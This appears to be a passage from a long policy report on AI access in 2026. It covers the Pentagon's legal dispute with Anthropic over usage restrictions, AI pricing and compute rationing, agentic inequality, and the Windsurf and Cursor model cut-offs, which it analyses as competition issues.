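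Anthropic also has an interest in the government judging only models, not users. Anthropic would then keep choosing its customers and setting the terms on which they use Claude, including when the customer is the government.

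## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

Most customers of an AI company either accept its terms or don't use its products, but the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic change its terms. The dispute reached a crisis point in February 2026, before Project Glasswing and the export order, and was still in the courts in late November.

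### The two uses Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

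In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude.

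On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he did not, Hegseth would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

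Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

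Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Since January, his department had also required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so companies that signed later presumably accepted that clause in some form. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". OpenAI apparently did get some safeguard, and Amodei is a poor judge of its value because his company had just lost the business to OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

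### What the label does in law

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. CGTN (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive one. Hegseth relied on two statutes with slightly different wording, and much of the litigation depended on that difference.

The older statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an agency's information technology. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

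Neither statute authorizes restrictions as broad as those announced on 27 February. Under either one, a contractor barred from using Claude in a weapons system could still use it to answer calls from civilian customers.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Blocked by the California court |
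| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Cancelled by the California court |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems, including contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

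### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 Act go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the other measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing how the military gets AI during a conflict.

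Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

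Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused Section 3252. She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that she granted a permanent injunction and cancelled the designation.

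On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way under the 2018 Act, by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that Anthropic's restrictions created a risk the statute covers. The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so the word includes training a model to refuse certain tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer to the point that Anthropic has no remote switch, which was that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This seems to be the best argument in the opinion, because a customer with its own copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next version.

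Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" as limiting the statute to deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also points to other threats. Henderson's reading seems more natural, because published licence terms would be out of place in a list that begins with sabotage. The majority does have one good textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 rather than "an adversary".

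The two courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes a passage noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. This is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal, not its campaigning, ended the business relationship. It doesn't explain why contractors had to cut every tie with Anthropic, or why the government complained about the press in its own memo. Both courts may be partly right, since the appeals court was reviewing a much narrower measure.

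On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court was likely to agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a company may limit what the state does

The dispute mixed two questions: whether a private company may decide what an elected government does with a tool, and whether a government may punish a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Someone could consistently think that Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's clause and that the government should not have punished it for refusing.

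Nobody elected Amodei, and if company executives can set military policy, they could also set policies that Anthropic's supporters would hate. For example, another company could forbid the military to use its model to defend a particular ally.

Someone also has to interpret a limit, possibly during an operation. Michael said Anthropic told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In another incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander can't plan an operation assuming that a supplier won't object.

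The argument for Anthropic's position is that a promise to stay within the law protects people only as well as the law does. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy the location records of a million people. If it has too few analysts to study them all, most of those people keep their privacy. An agency using AI could study every record, which would be mass surveillance without any change in the law. Congress might take years to respond, whereas a contract can forbid the practice immediately. Contractual limits could matter more if AI replaces officials who might have refused to carry out the surveillance.

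Anthropic also did not take the decision away from the government, which could buy a different model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This defence requires that other suppliers be available. If every leading company imposed the same limit, the limit would work like a law that nobody had passed. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had plenty of choice in February 2026.

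The two limits also have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on the model's reliability, which Anthropic understands well because it trained and tested the model. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load for a similar reason, and Anthropic could lift its limit when the model improves. The limit on surveillance was a judgement about liberty, on which Anthropic's executives have no special authority. But the public may gain more from this limit, because it covers the area where the law is furthest behind the technology. It is easiest to defend if it is narrow, public and temporary, ending once Congress has decided the matter.

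### Whether a government may punish a refusal

Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer said so at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Lin agreed. The dispute was over the measures that went further.

The government had a reasonable argument for some of them, because Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products. If a contractor builds it into planning software, the Pentagon comes to depend on terms it has rejected. The appeals court accepted that checking every use by every contractor would be slow and uncertain, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead. The government's lawyer also told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court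 arguments* (2026).

These are good reasons to keep Claude out of military systems, but they don't justify the other restrictions, some of which would not make weapons more dependable. In the March ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin observed that the measures would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website and would disqualify a defence contractor for running its customer service chatbot on Claude.

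The measures did some damage before Lin blocked them. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

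The surviving designation may still have effects beyond its legal scope. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation requires much less, but a cautious contractor may find a complete ban easier than proving that Claude was never used in its military work.

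Punishment also affects companies outside the dispute. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being treated as a national security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn the 2018 Act into a means of coercing suppliers. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This overstates the power, since the Act covers only information technology and courts can still review each exclusion. But the majority required no evidence of hostility, and it treated any failure to give Anthropic advance notice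 as harmless.

A contract can restrain officials only if the supplier can refuse to change it and still stay in business. If the government may respond to a refusal by damaging the supplier's other business, the restraint will fail when officials most want to remove it.

### Who sets the terms now

For now, Anthropic can set its own terms of use, and the Pentagon can exclude the company because of them. In the language of the fisheries analysis, the Pentagon was an authorised user that wanted the right to manage its own use. Unlike an ordinary subscriber, it could negotiate for that right and retaliate when it didn't get it.

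How much the September ruling strengthens the government will depend on the supplier. Anthropic could keep its two limits because it has large commercial revenues and a model, Mythos, that other agencies wanted even while the dispute was in court. A small company that depends on defence contracts would probably have to accept "all lawful uses", whatever it thought of the law.

In either case, executives and officials settle the terms between themselves, and the people the military might watch or target have no say. Congress could decide when agencies may use AI to search Americans' data and how much control humans must have over weapons. Suppliers could then agree to "all lawful uses" much more easily.

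## Access by price and by rationing

The Pentagon could argue with Anthropic over its terms, but most people and businesses get AI through the market, either by paying a published price or by using a free version. In theory this is the simplest way to allocate access, because the provider names a price and serves whoever pays it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how much each customer can use, because they don't have enough chips to meet all the demand at their advertised prices.

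### What access costs

The two companies have similar price lists. The subscription prices below come mainly from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The metered prices, charged per million tokens of input and output, come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
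|---|---|---|
| Free plan | Unlimited text messages | Limited use |
| Standard plan | Plus, $20 a month | Pro, $20 a month |
| Top individual plan | Pro 500, $500 a month | Ultra, $200 a month |
| Metered use, largest public model in October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 input, $50 output | Fable 5.1: $10 input, $50 output |
| Metered use, a smaller model | GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 input, $10 output | Opus 5.5: $4 input, $20 output |

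OpenAI also sells Pro plans at $100 and $200, and Anthropic sells a Max plan at $100.

Free ChatGPT users can now ask as many questions as subscribers, but not always of the same model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had removed the free plan's limit on text chats. The same announcement gave Plus and Pro subscribers an option that produces more reliable answers, and when GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, not every plan included it.

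### How providers ration scarce computing

Under a flat monthly fee, another hour of use costs the subscriber nothing, so the provider has to set some limit. It keeps the fee steady and adjusts what subscribers get for it. Raising the fee until demand fell to what its chips can handle would drive customers to competitors, perhaps for good, and a fee high enough for the busiest hour of the week would leave chips idle during the rest.

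The crudest way to ration access is to stop taking customers. OpenAI closed its $200 plan to newcomers on 10 September, a week after launching GPT-6 Astra, because demand was so high. The plan reopened on 30 September at the same price with about half the previous allowance, measured at metered prices (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI said this was because its models had become cheaper. GPT-6 Sol did cost half as much as the model it replaced, but Astra's price had not fallen, so a subscriber who wanted only the best model presumably got about half as much of it for the same $200.

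Constantin (2026) reported in *A new renaissance of creativity* that, the day before the plan reopened, OpenAI launched a $500 plan. Its main attraction is Ultrafast, a quicker version of Astra. At launch, subscribers on the cheaper Pro plans could not get Ultrafast even by buying extra credits.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Fable 5. It changed its plans several times, blaming unexpectedly high demand, and in July settled on including the model in its more expensive subscriptions at about half the normal usage limits. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reports that subscribers on the $20 plan had to pay for Fable 5 with credits, though they received a one-time credit of $100. Access also depends on trust. In October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers but kept it for some newer accounts.

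Large organisations can buy more reliable access through enterprise contracts, in which they typically commit to minimum spending and negotiate usage limits, support and sometimes reserved capacity. The terms are usually private, so a small firm can't tell whether a larger competitor pays less per token or gets served first when chips run short.

Ordinary subscribers have no such protection. In November OpenAI said it had been undercounting usage since the launch of GPT-6.2. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reports that the correction meant paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. At 40%, the same fee buys about 29% less work. OpenAI was entitled to correct a mistake, but few other businesses could cut what a customer gets by that much mid-subscription.

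### Why AI gets cheaper while the best AI costs more

The price of any given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's attempt to measure the fall. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests, which covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

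The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that leads don't last.

The exact rate at which prices are falling is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of only about threefold a year for a hard mathematics test. All of these estimates show a rapid fall, but a test score is an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, where somebody has to check the results and redo the failures.

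The price of the best model may not fall, because each new best model is a different product. OpenAI's strongest public model in early August 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. In early September it was Astra, at $10 and $50. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra, at a fifth of Astra's price, and Woolf found the two comparable. Customers who could not wait for GPT-6.1 Sol paid more than they had for the best model in August.

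People also use far more tokens than they did. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, calls the model again and again and re-reads its earlier work each time. Take a simple question with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At Astra's prices the answer costs 3 cents. Now suppose an agent makes 100 calls, reads 50,000 tokens of new material, writes another 50,000 and re-reads 50,000 tokens at every call. (These quantities are invented, but the prices are real, including Astra's reduced rate of $1 per million for tokens it has already read.)

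| | Simple question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.005 | $0.50 |
| Re-reading | None | $5.00 |
| Output | $0.025 | $2.50 |
| Total | $0.03 | $8.00 |

The agent task costs more than 250 times as much as the question. On GPT-6.1 Sol it would cost much less, about $1.10, but that is still far more than a chat on the most expensive model.

Falling prices have made agents affordable for many more people, and total use has risen sharply. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one connection, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in a week in late November 2026. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the share used by agents rose from 19% to 79%. Some of that growth must come from customers switching to OpenRouter, but use also grew at Vercel, a similar service, where the average cost per token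 fell by more than half between April and October while total spending rose. Litowitz and colleagues compare this with nineteenth-century Britain, where more efficient steam engines made coal worth using in new industries and total coal use rose.

### Twenty dollars a month and $2,400 a day

The heaviest users work at the AI companies. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figure was just over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026), so it roughly quadrupled in about two months, even though OpenAI was cutting its prices. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, found a similar growth rate.

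Someone who spent $20 a month on metered use of Astra could run two and a half of the agent tasks described above. The median researcher's spending would pay for 300 of them a day, or 6,300 in a month of 21 working days. That researcher spends $20 every 12 minutes, averaged over a 24-hour day.

This comparison somewhat understates what the subscription provides, because a subscription usually allows more use than the same money would buy at metered prices. If the allowance is worth ten times the fee, the subscriber can run 25 tasks a month, and the researcher still runs about 250 times as many. OpenAI also spends less than $2,400 a day, because it pays the cost of running its own models rather than the list price. An outsider working the same way would pay close to the full amount, so a university scientist with a $20,000 computing grant would use it up in just over eight days.

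Researchers aren't the only people at OpenAI who work like this. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the median user in its legal department generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 56-fold in research. OpenAI was choosing to use enormous amounts of its own AI in nearly every department while it turned away customers willing to pay $200 a month. Employees who pay nothing for AI will surely waste some of it, and spending 250 times as much doesn't make anyone 250 times as productive.

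### Whether access will narrow

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicts that this kind of scarcity will get worse. In *Cut Off*, written soon after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, he argues against the common belief that AI will soon be abundant and that only skill in using it will matter.

His economic argument contrasts AI with ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor costs Microsoft almost nothing, so it wants to sell to every person and country that will pay. But each additional user of an AI model needs chips that could have served someone else, so a willing buyer has much less bargaining power than a software buyer, and customers who earn the most from each token will outbid the others. He doesn't think greater efficiency will help, because it makes only last year's model cheap, and a company competing with rivals or a bank defending itself against hackers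 needs this year's, which is still expensive.

Security concerns narrow access further. Developers will hold back models that could help criminals. They will also check customers more strictly to stop competitors from copying a model through its answers, because Leicht thinks no developer can recover its costs if others can copy its work within six months. He expects the US government, once it has a role in approving access, to use that power for its own ends, including in trade negotiations. In the world he describes, a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, then to businesses that have passed thorough checks. Everyone else gets it months later through limited products, often without enough tokens to use it well.

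Much of this has come true. The White House's list of trusted partners and the identity checks for security models look much like his circles of access. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Leicht's forecast about prices has been less accurate. He wrote that a second Mythos would not be cheaper than the first, but Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and cost 60% less per token. In September OpenAI and Anthropic announced large price cuts on the same day. Woolf attributes part of the fall to competition between the two companies and with cheaper open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leading companies keep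 making each level of ability cheaper as well as reaching new ones.

In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) thinks investors are mostly not subsidizing these prices. If they were, the prices would be poor evidence, because the subsidies could end at any time. He looks at Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the leading ones, which many companies sell. A company that only runs someone else's model has little reason to lose money on each token, so its price is a fair guide to what the computing costs.

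Open models also limit how far access can fall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The evidence from 2026 supports half of Leicht's argument. Access has narrowed for the most dangerous capabilities, and subscribers have at times faced tighter limits on how much they can use the newest model. Access has widened almost everywhere else. Whether a delay of a few months matters still depends on the user's line of work.

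### Who uses advanced AI

According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million paying subscribers by mid-2026, so roughly one user in eighteen paid. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look up information. Only a small fraction of the subscribers ran coding agents.

In 2025, about 55% of EU companies with at least 250 employees used some form of AI, compared with about 17% of those with 10 to 49, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*. A large company can spread the cost of a specialist team over more workers and has more bargaining power when negotiating an enterprise contract.

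People in richer countries use AI more. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14% in the Global South, and that the gap had grown slightly. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that countries with 1% higher income per person typically had about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. Price is probably part of the reason. A $20-a-month subscription takes 0.4% of a $60,000 annual income but 8% of a $3,000 one.

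All these figures understate inequality in advanced use, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. The OpenAI spending figures suggest that the differences among users are now much larger than the difference between users and non-users.

Studies of how AI affects people's performance have found mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. The assistant was trained on the best workers' conversations, so its suggestions passed their methods on to beginners.

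Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Running a business requires deciding which problem to work on and which advice to ignore, which the AI adviser could not do for them.

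AI therefore seems to narrow gaps when the task is well defined and the tool contains the experts' knowledge, and to widen them when the user's own judgement matters. But in each study, everyone who had the chat assistant had the same one for free, and both assistants were much weaker than today's agents. The studies show how people benefit from equal access, but they don't show what happens when one person has a few agent tasks a month and another has thousands.

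### Agentic inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) call this problem "agentic inequality" in a paper of that name. They mean differences in power and opportunity that arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. People can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run.

The third difference, which sets agents apart from earlier technology, is how many a person can use at once. A rich person may have a better laptop than a poor person, but each person can use only one at a time. Agents need little attention, so someone with enough money can have a thousand of them acting on their behalf at once. Agents can also act against each other.

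A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for an operation can use a $20 AI subscription to understand the policy and write a good appeal, which she might once have needed a lawyer to do. But the insurer can have AI agents examine her entire medical history, compare her appeal with every earlier case and draft a reply within minutes, for her and for every other patient. She may therefore be better informed than she would have been ten years ago but less likely to win.

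Cheaper AI solves only part of this problem. A 13-fold fall in price helps a great deal when someone is learning a language or checking a contract, because only the quality of their own AI matters. In a lawsuit, a negotiation or an election campaign, the result depends on how their AI compares with the other side's, and lower prices let the other side buy more too. Limiting each side's use of AI could help in some of these contests, much as courts already limit the length of written arguments.

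### The case for selling access, and its limits

The economic case for allocating AI by price is strong. When chips are scarce, pricing directs them to whoever will pay the most. A programmer who can finish a $500 job with $8 of AI will buy it, and someone who wants $2 worth of amusement will use a cheaper model. No official has to compare the two. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* makes the seller's version of this argument, that subscriptions and metered prices let customers spend more as they find more value. Selling access also raises money for more chips, which a committee handing out free access would not do.

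Above all, someone buying at a published price doesn't need permission. They don't have to belong to a favoured industry, explain what the AI is for or stay on good terms with the White House. A hospital software company that nobody at Anthropic or in Washington has heard of can start work the same afternoon. So when several companies compete to sell access, each has much less power over individual users than Anthropic had over applicants to Glasswing.

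The argument's main weakness is that what people will pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose a hedge fund would pay $5,000 for an analysis that slightly improves its trading, while a rural clinic could use the same computing to catch dangerous prescription errors but has only $200 to spend. The fund gets the computing because it has more money, so its higher bid is very weak evidence about which use would do more good.

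Buyers also ignore benefits to other people. A volunteer who repairs a flaw in Linux protects millions of computers but earns nothing from most of their owners, so she will buy less AI than would be best for everyone. Anthropic's free credits for open-source developers partly correct this, as would the public subsidies that some governments are considering. Buyers can also spend too much on AI that mainly takes business from someone else. If two law firms each spend $1 million on agents to win the same client, both may be acting sensibly, but the client's gain may be worth much less than $2 million. Charging for access also doesn't keep out criminals, who can often pay high prices.

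A market can leave people out for a long time, as it did with electricity in the United States. By 1930 nearly 90% of urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, because private companies saw little profit in running wires to scattered customers. Federal loans eventually closed the gap. AI doesn't need a new wire to each customer, and free plans already reach far more people than electricity did at a similar age. But as Axios points out, access to the best models remains scarce and expensive, and many people with free access don't know what to do with it.

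Selling access also protects customers only while the provider is willing to sell to them. A provider with published prices can still refuse a customer, and AI companies have sometimes refused businesses that compete with them.

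## Windsurf, Cursor and the case for regulating AI companies as utilities

Windsurf made a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request, which relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude with five days' notice, after press reports that OpenAI was buying the company. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a larger coding tool, because SpaceX had bought it. Several legal scholars think such cases show that AI companies need rules like those governments once wrote for railways and telephone companies.

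### Two coding tools and their suppliers

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses the Windsurf case to argue for a new law. The paper, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, relies mainly on press reports. By April 2025 Windsurf's sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. On 5 May reporters said the two companies had agreed on a deal. Within a month Anthropic told Windsurf that it was ending Windsurf's access to Claude Sonnet models, and some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

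Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both may be true, since a company short of chips has little reason to use them to serve a competitor. But Anthropic also sold its own coding agent, Claude Code, so it gained a little whenever Windsurf became less useful.

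Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over its expected sale to OpenAI, but the sale never took place. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude.

Cursor had more warning. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI proposed to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, 76 days away, and said it would supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives the reasons. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract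 also let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia write in the Reuters report *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the tool.

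The cut-off never took effect. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use its models and their answers. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that more developers and businesses will get GPT-6 Astra. Cursor had apparently gone without Astra as a built-in choice for about three months, so the notice still did some harm.

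Anthropic refused to supply a coding tool that a competitor was expected to buy, but a year later it offered more to one that a competitor already owned. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing. This is an inference, but a plausible one. SpaceX had something its suppliers needed, unlike a start-up with only subscription income.

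### How foreclosure works

A company forecloses a competitor when it controls something the competitor needs and uses that control to weaken or exclude the competitor. The company must therefore both supply the competitor and compete with it, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude to other coding tools and also sells Claude Code. Foreclosure is total if the company refuses to supply the competitor, and partial if it keeps supplying but on worse terms, even if the price stays the same.

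Speed is one such term. Suppose a coding agent calls a model 200 times during a task. If the provider answers its own agent in two seconds and an independent agent in five, the task takes under 7 minutes in one product and nearly 17 in the other. Small differences in quality also add up. If a 50-step task fails whenever any step fails, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time completes 36%. (These numbers are invented.) A provider could create such a gap by giving its own product a new model a few weeks early. It could also set a usage limit that a competitor reaches at the busiest hour.

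Something similar has already happened with chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer agency, into a large cloud company. The company had given a start-up lower priority for its best chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

An AI provider can use its prices to shut out a competitor even when it charges every outside customer the same. If a $200 plan for the provider's own coding agent includes use that would cost $1,000 at metered prices, a company that paid those prices and matched the plan with an independent agent would lose $800 on every customer who used the full allowance. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

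Foreclosure costs the provider revenue. Suppose the provider earns $30 a month from each person who uses its model through an independent tool, and $60 from each person who uses its own tool. If it cuts off an independent tool with 1,000 users, it loses $30,000 a month and needs half of those users to switch to its own tool to break even. When there are good alternatives, most users will probably go elsewhere.

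During a chip shortage, however, the provider can sell the freed computing to somebody else for about the same $30, so it loses almost nothing, and every user who switches is extra profit. Competition therefore protects customers least when computing is scarce, as it has been for most of 2026. Anthropic's claim of limited capacity also doesn't settle whether it was foreclosing Windsurf, because a provider loses little money by foreclosing a customer during a shortage.

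### Training rival models

The Cursor dispute involved a second kind of competitor, one that builds its own models. The leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and OpenAI points out that xAI's own terms contain a similar ban. IDC explains that Cursor worried OpenAI in particular because a busy coding tool produces a huge stream of answers about writing, testing and repairing software, which would be valuable training material for Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models, so the notice responded to a risk created by Cursor's new owner.

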